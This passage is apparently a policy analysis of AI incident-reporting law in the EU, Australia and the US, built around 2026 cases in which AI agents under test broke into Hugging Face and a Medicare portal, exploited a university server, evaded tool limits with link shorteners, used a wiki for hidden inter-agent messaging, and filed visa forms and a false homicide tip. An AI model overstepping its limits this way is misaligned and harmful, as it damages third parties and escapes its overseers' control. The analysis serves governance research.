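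OpenAI's choice of models weakens his argument. An unreleased research model did most of the hacking, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol has been released in Europe, so OpenAI had duties under the Act to secure it and report serious incidents. A Commission official has gone further, saying the Act can apply whenever a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

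*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If OpenAI had happened to test only the research model that night, and not GPT-5.6 Sol as well, the same damage to Hugging Face might have created no duty to report. This is a serious weakness, because developers usually test their most capable models before release, often with some safeguards switched off. The official's broader reading would close the gap, but a developer facing a fine could challenge it in court.

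### What the Commission received

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their models' intrusions before the intrusions became public, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission therefore knew about OpenAI's incident by 21 July, well within the code's five-day limit. OpenAI's notification is the best evidence that a legal duty of uncertain scope can prompt a report, though the company was about to announce the incident anyway.

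OpenAI's record of reporting less serious incidents is harder to establish. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over an abandoned German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, generating about 18,000 posts in two months. The Next Web, relying on Reuters, says a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about this but would not say when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, from 18 September, says OpenAI had not reported it. Both accounts refer to the same Commission warning about the quality of incident reports, so at least one of them probably misunderstood the Commission.

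Euractiv also reports that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a third incident, in which its agents used RubyGems, an online library of software packages. The Commission knew about it and was in contact with the company. Independent researchers said the agents had looked for a security flaw to exploit. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and described the activity as harmless. If OpenAI was right, it probably had nothing to report, but the incident shows how much the reporting system depends on a developer's own account of what its models did.

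Reporting to the AI Office brings limited protection. According to act legal, the Commission's reporting template states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may help a company that worries about how a court would read its report, but the Commission can still investigate and fine the company. It can also fine a company for supplying incomplete information, so a hurried first report could itself lead to a fine. Arnold and Llerena note that the Act allows the Commission to share information with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements, so a report could eventually reach the US government.

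### The price of volunteering

Investigations followed OpenAI's disclosure. California's attorney general announced one, and Alabama's sent the company a subpoena in late August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. The European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in August, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). By October, Hardwareluxx reports, the Commission had found the information volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and demanded more, although it had not found that either company broke the law.

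The details that OpenAI published also gave its critics material. Axios based its headline on alarms that OpenAI's staff had missed, which the company itself had disclosed. Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. According to KQED, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed such escapes as of late July. Other developers may have had no escapes, but any that had one and kept quiet avoided the subpoenas.

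Some of this scrutiny would have come anyway, because Hugging Face had already announced the breach and called law enforcement. Investigators would have treated OpenAI far more harshly if OpenAI had hidden its role and they had traced the attack back to it. Early contact also helped OpenAI's relationship with Hugging Face. Delangue publicly thanked OpenAI for its cooperation, and the two companies investigated together. That goodwill matters to a developer whose model breaks into another company's systems, because the victim can sue.

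OpenAI was slower to disclose the incidents that outsiders were less likely to discover. It confirmed the German wiki case on 5 September, after outside researchers had found it, and Reuters established that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks. This fits the reporting formula, but OpenAI may also have waited because the wiki incident did much less damage, or because there was no agreed standard for when to disclose behaviour that harmed nobody.

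*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) quotes Timothy Laseter, a business professor at the University of Virginia, who fears that companies will hide weaknesses if reporting them automatically brings punishment. His colleague Chris Parker compares the problem to product recalls, where a company may discover a defect that neither customers nor regulators can see. Companies will report fewer defects if regulators punish every recall, but they have less reason to make safe products if regulators never punish anyone.

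A clear duty to report would reduce the disadvantage of reporting first, because competitors that stayed silent would be breaking the law. OpenAI, which had not supported SB 53 before it passed, asked California on 21 August to extend the Act to models still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes OpenAI's proposed wording, which would have developers monitor for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This describes what happened to Hugging Face, but it would not cover the theft of OpenAI's own weights.

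## Australia's limited-use law and the OpenAI Medicare breach

Australian law restricts what the country's cyber officials may do with information that a company volunteers about a security incident. They may use it to limit the damage and pursue the attacker, but generally not to help a regulator penalise the company. In June 2026, while this law was in force, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had identified the break-in by mid-August but did not tell the government until 10 September, through a public mailbox that the law does not cover.

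### A response to Optus and Medibank

In 2022, hackers stole information about millions of customers from the telephone company Optus and the health insurer Medibank. Officials said afterwards that companies under attack were consulting lawyers before they accepted the government's help. An intruder can copy more files during that delay, but the lawyers had reason to be careful, because the agency that helped could pass evidence of poor security to a regulator.

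Parliament passed two similar rules in November 2024. One covers what companies tell the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who leads the government's response to serious incidents. *The Cyber Security Bill 2024*, a parliamentary committee report on the draft law, describes this rule as restricting the sharing of that information with other agencies, including regulators.

The other rule covers the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence agency that also helps organisations recover from attacks. Its help is free, and the new rule did not change what ASD offers, according to the agency's *Limited use obligation is now law* (2024). The law firm Lander & Rogers' *Intelligence Services and Other Legislation Amendment (Cyber Security) Bill* explains that the rule protects both what a company tells ASD and what ASD acquires or prepares while helping. If an ASD engineer finds an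 unprotected account that the company had not mentioned, the rule should therefore cover that discovery too.

Australia's promise is in statute, so a new agency head cannot withdraw it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre makes a similar promise, but only in a memorandum.

### Who the law protects

The *Cyber Security Act 2024* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) covers a company if an incident has directly or indirectly affected it, or could reasonably be expected to. The company must also carry on a business in Australia or be responsible for critical infrastructure, such as a power station. It must give the information to the Coordinator voluntarily, but can do so in response to a request. A lawyer or other representative can provide the information on the company's behalf.

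A company may not know in the first hours of an attack how serious it is. The Coordinator's own office, the National Office of Cyber Security, says in its factsheet *Limited Use for the National Cyber Security Coordinator* (2026) that the protection still applies if the incident turns out to be minor or not a cyber incident at all.

The Coordinator can share the most when an incident is "significant". This means that it threatens Australia's stability, defence or security, or is likely to be of serious concern to the Australian people. The Coordinator may then pass on the company's information for these purposes:

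- helping the company recover
- helping federal and state agencies deal with the incident
- briefing ministers
- protecting critical infrastructure or preventing serious harm to the country
- supporting the intelligence agencies
- helping police and other enforcement bodies, for example to find the attacker

For a minor cyber incident, the Coordinator may only direct the company to other services, coordinate a government response and brief ministers.

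Agencies that receive the information must follow similar limits. In an example from the National Office of Cyber Security, a telephone company refuses to pay a ransom and the criminals publish millions of customers' driving licence and passport details. The Coordinator can brief the state agencies that issue licences so they can prepare replacements. Those agencies may not use the briefing to help a regulator build a case against the company. But the company must still report to its own regulators, and the law does not protect what it tells them, even if it gives them the same facts.

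### What remains open

The table compares how the law treats a company's own account of an incident with how it treats the same facts when officials or plaintiffs get them from other sources.

| Possible use against the company | What it told the Coordinator | The same facts from another source |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating a civil offence, such as a breach of privacy law | Prohibited | Allowed |
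| Investigating a crime by the company | Allowed | Allowed |
| Evidence in a criminal trial or a lawsuit | Prohibited, with a few exceptions such as lying to officials | Allowed |
| Evidence in a coroner's inquiry or royal commission | Not prohibited | Allowed |

Police can therefore use a company's account as a lead but not as evidence at its trial. Suppose Northlake tells the Coordinator that a manager ignored an alarm, and police suspect a crime. They can question the manager, seize his emails and use the emails in court. The US aviation system's protections also exclude crimes, but Australia's law at least keeps the company's own account out of the trial.

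The exception for coroners could matter if criminals used a stolen AI model to attack a hospital and a patient died. A coroner could then examine what the developer had told the Coordinator about the theft.

Regulators keep their own powers to demand information, and the National Office of Cyber Security warns companies that limited use is "not a 'safe harbour'". The law restricts how the information companies report can be used, but companies remain liable for the breach itself.

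Customers can still sue over the breach. They cannot get the Coordinator's files through a freedom-of-information request, and the government can usually prevent them from forcing the Coordinator's staff to testify. A company also does not lose legal privilege by sharing information with the Coordinator. But customers can seek the company's logs and emails as in any other lawsuit. The Act's ban on use as evidence applies to information that a government body obtained from the company and still holds, so a plaintiff might argue that it does not cover the company's own copy of its briefing. The American law of 2022 is clearer because it expressly protects documents that a company wrote only to prepare its report.

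Because of these gaps, a company still has reason to call its lawyers. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) suggests on its page about the rule that companies seek advice on how the protection applies when they hire lawyers or outside investigators. The law may shorten a company's conversation with its lawyers, since they can now point to a statute that prevents ASD from simply passing the company's account to a regulator for a civil case.

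### Reports of ransom payments

Since May 2025 the Act has also required companies to report a ransom payment within 72 hours of making it, or of learning that somebody else has made it on their behalf. The report must describe the incident, the demand, the payment and any communication with the criminals, so far as the company knows or can reasonably find out. Businesses with revenue below A$3 million are exempt, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Australia's 2024 cyber security reforms* (2024).

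The Act calls these "ransomware payments" but defines them as payments or benefits to someone seeking to benefit from a cyber security incident. A company could not avoid the duty to report by calling the payment a bug bounty, as Uber did. Northlake would also have to report if it did business in Australia, met the revenue threshold and paid a thief to delete its stolen weights. This part of the Act would not require a report if Northlake hid the theft without paying, because the duty does not cover demands or the breach itself.

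When the duty began, the maximum penalty for missing the deadline was A$19,800 for an individual and A$99,000 for a company. A company willing to pay millions for a criminal's silence is unlikely to report the payment just to avoid a fine of that size. The Act gives it more reason to report by restricting how officials can use the information, much as it does for voluntary briefings. The company also cannot be liable for damages for complying in good faith.

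Officials can still use a ransom report to investigate crimes, which may include the payment itself. Johnson Winter Slattery's *Cyber Security Act 2024 compulsory ransom payment reporting and voluntary disclosures* warns that a payment could break sanctions, money-laundering or terrorism-financing laws. Companies in Australia have no right to refuse to incriminate themselves. The law firm knew of no prosecutions over ransom payments when it wrote, but a company that suspects it has paid a sanctioned gang may still fear that reporting the payment will get it prosecuted.

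No good public evidence yet shows whether companies have become more likely to report. In the Sophos survey, 90% of Australian ransomware victims said they had reported the attack even before the law, which left little room for improvement. The number of payment reports would be hard to interpret on its own, because a fall could mean fewer companies are paying or more are hiding their payments. HSF Kramer doubts the data will be very useful without the number of companies that received demands, and thinks the exempt small businesses may be the most likely to pay. It does expect the duty to discourage some payments, because companies worry about their reputations.

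### An agent looks for health statistics

OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model to find information about public spending on medicines, as part of a test. The model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The model then turned to the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare and welfare payments.

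When the portal refused some of the model's requests, the model looked for a workaround and found that it could run commands on the server through the public search page, without an account or password. OpenAI told Services Australia that the model had used this flaw to read parts of the server's program files and settings, list other files, and create and read back a small test file. The company had found no evidence that the model saw patients' records, took login details or left itself a way back in.

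Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the information was "not particularly sensitive" and that the government had since published it, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). He compared the portal's security to a low fence the agent had climbed. The agent had also visited three other government websites, including the institute's. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported in September that Marles considered those visits "entirely normal" because the agent had reached only public information. The later account of a failed attempt to get the institute's non-public data suggests his assessment was too generous.

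The table uses Australian Eastern Standard Time. The break-in happened on the morning of 19 June, Canberra time, when it was still 18 June in California, so some accounts give the earlier date.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox for security tips from the public |
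| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check |
| 14 September | They begin to test whether the flaw is real |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, and the agency tells ASD |
| About 18 September | Services Australia tells its minister, Katy Gallagher |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator |
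| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach |

### OpenAI's delay and the government's

The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. For most of the first 54 days, up to 12 August, OpenAI had probably not noticed it. The company found it only when it searched records of billions of tests and training runs, a review it began after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. It then took at least another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia.

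The government accounted for the remaining 14 days. Nobody at Services Australia read the email for almost 36 hours, and the agency began testing the flaw only after a weekend. ASD heard on 15 September, but the Coordinator, who leads the response to serious incidents, did not hear until four days later. Fortune reports that officials were not confident they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. They may therefore have needed some of the last few days to check the facts.

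OpenAI also caused part of the government's delay by using the public mailbox. ASD is the government's first point of contact for organisations dealing with a cyber incident, and it could have started work up to five days earlier if OpenAI had called it on 10 September. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) records that Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about both the delay and the method.

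The mailbox was a reasonable place for an outside researcher to report a flaw, but OpenAI's own model had already exploited the flaw its email focused on. Uber's managers also described a break-in as security research, but they did it to deceive the government, whereas OpenAI explained what its model had done and offered to provide evidence.

OpenAI had at least one better opportunity to disclose the breach. Marles met Altman in California in early September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026), about three weeks after the security team recorded the incident. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it by then.

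OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A review of billions of records probably produced many false alarms, so some checking made sense. But Services Australia could examine its own server, and took only a day or so to confirm the flaw once it began testing. An early warning would also have let it fix the flaw sooner, and anyone else who found the flaw before mid-September could have used it.

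OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted much of this criticism at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, at which Altman had declined to appear. Kwon apologised and said the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports. He said OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately and update them regularly. The company was extending its search for other incidents back to November 2025.

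### Could OpenAI have claimed the protection?

The limited-use law did not protect OpenAI's email of 10 September to Services Australia, because the law covers only what a company gives the Coordinator or ASD. The official guidance does not address whether OpenAI could have claimed protection if it had gone to the Coordinator first, so the following analysis relies on the wording of the Act.

For significant incidents, the Act protects an "impacted entity", and on a literal reading OpenAI would qualify. The Act does not exclude a company that caused the incident, and an indirect impact is enough. OpenAI could say that the break-in forced it to investigate, exposed it to legal claims and damaged its reputation. It also probably carries on a business in Australia, because it sells its products to Australians, though a court might ask which of its companies does so.

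Counting legal trouble as an impact fits poorly with Parliament's aim of helping organisations "respond to, mitigate or resolve" incidents that had happened to them. It would let almost anyone who broke into a computer claim to be an impacted entity once the authorities started asking questions. But the Act is also meant to get information to the government quickly, and when a model carries out an intrusion, the developer may be the only party that has that information. The exception for crimes also limits the danger of protecting real hackers, since police could still investigate them.

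OpenAI's claim might have been stronger if the incident was not significant. For such incidents, the Act's wording omits the conditions about impact and business in Australia, and calls whoever provides the information the "impacted entity". The Coordinator's factsheet still lists both conditions for everyone, so officials may read the Act more narrowly. Marles called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor", but Albanese told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern". Albanese's description fits the definition of a significant incident, which includes anything likely to be of serious concern to the Australian people.

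If a thief copied Northlake's weights, Northlake would be the victim and would clearly qualify for the law's protection, provided it did business in Australia. If its model broke into a hospital supplier, Northlake could argue that it qualified, but a court might not agree. Its argument would be stronger if the model had first taken over some of Northlake's own systems, as OpenAI's models did before they reached Hugging Face.

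Even a successful claim would have helped OpenAI only a little. Services Australia could study its own server, and regulators could demand OpenAI's records directly. The government could still announce a break-in at one of its own agencies. The main benefit to OpenAI would have been keeping its explanations out of court.

### The taskforce and the question of a crime

When he announced the breach, Albanese set up a taskforce to review the incident urgently. His department led it, with members including the Coordinator, ASD, the Australian AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. He also asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police. He said there would "obviously be legal consequences", according to MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI agent 'infiltrated' Australian government website, PM says*.

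By November the police had not opened an investigation. They told a parliamentary inquiry that this was because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government, as the victim, could have made that report. HeadTopics says the agent broke no current law, but neither the police nor a court has tested this.

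Intent is probably the main obstacle, because Australia's hacking offences generally require a person to intend the access and know it is unauthorised. OpenAI's staff had asked only for research on spending. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, wants to stop companies from escaping liability by saying they "did not know the computer was loaded".

The government had another way to study the incident, the Cyber Incident Review Board created by the Cyber Security Act. The Board can review an attack that involved new methods or seriously concerned the public, and its published reports cannot assign blame. But it can start only after the immediate response has ended, and the minister must approve the terms of its review. A taskforce could begin at once and also consider offences and new laws.

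### The planned duty to report

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the rapid review's recommendations. They include compulsory safety standards, deadlines for reporting breaches and other harm caused by AI, and a new regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties. Computertrends' Czech report *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* says developers currently decide whether to disclose such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to disclose them.

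The Australian government was already planning an AI law before the breach, but the breach gave it a much clearer reason to include incident reporting. Albanese said at a Sydney press conference, after meeting state leaders, that parliament would legislate early in 2027 (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*). According to HeadTopics, the government expects to publish national AI standards by the end of 2026 that specify how companies must notify it of incidents. It has not said how long companies will have to report.

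Companies that report on time are expected to get some protection from penalties. This could encourage faster reporting than OpenAI's, but its effect will depend largely on when the reporting period starts. If a company had 72 hours from the break-in, OpenAI would have missed the deadline more than seven weeks before it recorded the incident, and its late report would get no protection. If the period started on discovery, a company could delay its deadline by not looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it chose to search its old records, so a good rule would also require reasonable monitoring.

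The review also proposed a new crime of failing to prevent harm. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report based on the BBC's, says it would apply if a company develops a model that does harm and has not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. The government has agreed to consider options for criminal penalties but has not agreed to adopt a particular offence.

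Making careless testing a crime could weaken the limited-use law for AI developers. The Coordinator may currently pass on a protected company's account to help investigate a crime, but not a civil offence. A developer that described its careless testing to the Coordinator could then give the police their first lead. Parliament could avoid this by extending the ban on investigative use to the new offence, at least for companies that report promptly, but that would also make it harder to prosecute the most careless developers.

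### What the next developer may conclude

Its report mainly caused OpenAI embarrassment, and the company was not expected to face any legal penalty for the breach. It had to apologise publicly and faced the prime minister's anger while AI companies were trying to expand in Australia. The publicity came at a bad time for the industry. In an August survey by JWS Research, 44% of Australians saw AI mainly as a risk and only 17% as an opportunity, according to The Straits Times.

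Another developer might conclude that it should report sooner and call the right office. Much of Albanese's criticism was about OpenAI's delay and the mailbox it used, and officials repeatedly described the damage as small. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the October hearing that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". A prompt call to ASD might have spared OpenAI most of the criticism.

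A more cynical developer might notice that the government had not detected the break-in during the 83 days before OpenAI's email. Suppose Northlake's model carried out a similar break-in, and Northlake expected reporting it to cost $5 million in legal fees and lost business. If Northlake saw only a 5% chance of being caught, hiding the break-in would be cheaper unless exposure would cost more than $100 million. The planned penalties would raise the cost of exposure, but better detection might do more to encourage reporting. If agencies had a 25% chance of catching the break-in, reporting would be cheaper as long as exposure would cost more than $20 million.

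## Anthropic's disclosures and the White House demand of October 2026

On 29 September 2026, leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump. Ten days later, Anthropic told the White House that its models had misused real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The White House task force replied the same day that reporting such incidents was "not optional". Its leaders named no law requiring such reports and offered no protection to companies that complied.

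### The Accord: reports to the board

The agreement is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and several other executives attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

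Each company agreed to set up four layers of control. It would monitor its models during training and use, partly to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, and an outside auditor would check it again. An independent committee of the board would receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixed any problems.

None of these layers involves telling a government about an incident. If Northlake had signed the Accord and its model then broke into the hospital supplier, Northlake's directors should hear about it, but the company would not have promised to tell the supplier or any public authority. According to PYMNTS, the Accord also has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results.

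Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn its measures into law over time, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

### A search through old tests

Anthropic began looking for incidents in July, after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. It encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

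The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each test. It missed some other tests with internet access, including one with a fourth intrusion, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). An initial scan found signs of internet access in 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found no further intrusions of similar severity, so it began looking for less serious behaviour.

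Anthropic published the results on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its own tools. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. It had briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved, but did not name the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

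Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Mythos Preview hit an error while using a university's public analysis tool. The model then found a flaw in the code on the university's server and exploited it so it could finish the calculation.

In another test, Anthropic gave an unreleased model a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real website and submitted the form there. These submissions were probably the visa applications, though Anthropic did not name the agency. The State Department confirmed receiving 20 applications through its public website. All were incomplete, so officials did not process them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

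The false homicide tip came from a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it submitted a tip saying it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page had not described a suspect. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The police website treated the tip as spam, so it never reached the homicide investigators.

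| Stage | False homicide tip | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| The model submits it | 18 July | One in May, 19 in August |
| Anthropic discovers it | 28 September | Late September |
| Anthropic tells the agency | 7 October | 8 October |

PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the 19 applications to August 2025, but Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* date them to August 2026.

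CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that the Philadelphia police announced the false tip on 9 October, before Anthropic's report appeared. The police said "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip was unacceptable, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

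Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip 81 days after the event. It had not noticed the tip for the first 72 days, and then took nine days to report it. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after recording it, though a false tip is also easier to check than a break-in. On 6 October, Dave Orr told Australia's parliament that Anthropic would have reported the Medicare breach within days. Anthropic had then known about the false tip for about a week, and it told the police the next day.

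### What the task force demanded

*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full reply from the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that Trump had created days earlier. The task force's leaders said Anthropic had told them about "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". They expected Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organisations and the public at once, and to help anyone it had harmed. They said all AI companies must report incidents immediately and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

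"Fraudulent" is a serious word to use about a company that has just come forward, because fraud generally requires knowing deception. Anthropic thought Haiku had been producing example content, and nothing public suggests that its staff wanted to mislead the police or the State Department. The false tip was still deceptive in effect, since it appeared to come from a person who knew something about a murder. But a lawyer at another developer would notice that officials had used the word "fraudulent" before any investigation had established a crime.

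"Unauthorized" also covers very different acts. Anyone can open the State Department's visa form, and the department said no one had compromised its systems. Running commands on a university's server is much closer to hacking. By describing all the incidents in the same terms, the task force made it harder for companies to tell which conduct it considered serious.

The task force's leaders called reporting "a critical national security obligation" but did not say where the obligation came from. They mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, which may be the Accord, but the Accord's four layers contain no duty to report. A White House statement cannot by itself create a legal duty for private companies; that requires a statute, a rule made under one, or a contract.

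The demand also leaves out details a company would need to comply. California's AI law defines a critical safety incident and allows 15 days to report one. The task force set no threshold of harm, so its demand could cover a single mistaken form. It didn't say when the reporting period starts. If the period starts with the event, Anthropic was ten weeks late before it knew about the false tip. If it starts with discovery, Anthropic took nine days, which may or may not count as immediate.

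It is unclear whom a company must tell. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that officials were requiring companies to notify the affected parties, but the statement itself also mentions the public and law enforcement. Telling the public before the affected organisation has repaired the flaw can do harm. Anthropic was sensible not to name the university for that reason, but an official could argue that this fell short of full transparency.

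The task force named no penalty for failing to report an incident. It also did not promise that a company's report would stay confidential or that reporting promptly would count in the company's favour. Suppose Northlake finds that its model sent a false tip to a police force in another city. If Northlake reports the tip, it must accept a public announcement and cooperate with prosecutors. The only consequence of silence mentioned in the task force's statement is that officials would be angry if they found out.

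The administration can put pressure on a developer without a reporting law, and it had already done so to Anthropic. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, report that Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over the company's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The Defense Department also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. One court permanently blocked a key designation, while an appeals court upheld another. In June the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models for 18 days.

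A developer might therefore obey the task force for fear of losing government contracts or foreign customers. The same history gives it reason to doubt that officials would treat its reports fairly. Rahman reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that Anthropic warned in an October filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that government bodies might "selectively" target it because of its positions on AI policy. Companies list remote risks in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic expected to be targeted.

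### The voluntary reporting practices of 16 October

A week after the task force's demand, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. National Law Review describes the three that deal with reporting.

A company should first notify everyone whose systems its agent compromised or exploited, including organisations that the agent only passed through on the way to its target. In the Hugging Face incident, this would include the owners of the four other services where OpenAI's models used accounts. The company should share timelines and transcripts with incident responders, and pass on lessons to its suppliers and other developers.

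It should then meet any legal duty to report to CISA or law enforcement. After that, the agencies invite it to send further details to two specialist centres, one at NIST and one at the NSA. These voluntary reports should cover incidents and near misses, and explain why the agent acted as it did. Finally, it should tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA.

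| | White House Accord | Task force's demand | Agencies' practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 September | 9 October | 16 October |
| Is it voluntary? | Yes | No, according to the task force | Yes, beyond existing legal duties |
| Who should hear of an incident | A committee of the company's board | Affected organisations and the public | Affected organisations, the two centres and, where appropriate, the public |
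| Penalty named | None | None | None |

The practices are more useful to a company than the demand because they tell it what to send and where. NIST and the NSA do not regulate AI companies, so the choice of recipients fits Wei and Heim's finding that companies may trust agencies that cannot punish them. The request for an explanation is also useful, because other developers would learn more from hearing that Northlake's model had lost access to its practice website and gone looking for a real one than from hearing only that it had entered a supplier's server.

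But an explanation is also what a plaintiff would most want to read. National Law Review notes that the agencies did not address legal privilege, and advises companies to put their lawyers in charge of investigations where appropriate. Neither it nor The Vanguard USA describes any promise of confidentiality for the voluntary reports. Existing cyber laws may not protect these reports, which go to NIST and the NSA, because the laws' strongest protections apply to data sent through the Department of Homeland Security's system and to reports made to CISA. Freedom-of-information law exempts some confidential business information, which might keep a transcript from journalists, but it would not stop another agency from asking for the transcript.

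Companies that ignore the practices could also face legal risk. National Law Review predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. If Northlake had an early near miss and didn't tell the two centres, the hospital supplier's lawyers could later cite that silence as evidence of carelessness.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency had begun the inquiry in the summer, so Anthropic's October report did not cause it. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in the month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives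 and said people at other AI companies had also received such demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

The FTC's power over deceptive practices could give the Accord some legal force that its text lacks, because six companies have publicly committed to controls that stop their models from hacking other systems. The Accord is short and general, though, so a violation would be hard to prove.

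Curi and colleagues report that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the White House task force. A company that reports an incident to the task force is therefore informing the head of an agency already investigating the industry. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre needs a company's consent to share its information with the data regulator. The October statement contains no similar restriction, and one would be hard to enforce while Ferguson serves on both bodies. He could stay out of cases that began with a report to the task force, or Congress could bar the FTC from using such reports.

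One advantage of this arrangement is that a company can inform several powerful offices at once, much as Colonial Pipeline did through the Department of Energy. But that department was helping Colonial restart a pipeline, whereas the task force has ordered AI companies to cooperate with law enforcement.

### Whether pressure produced more disclosure

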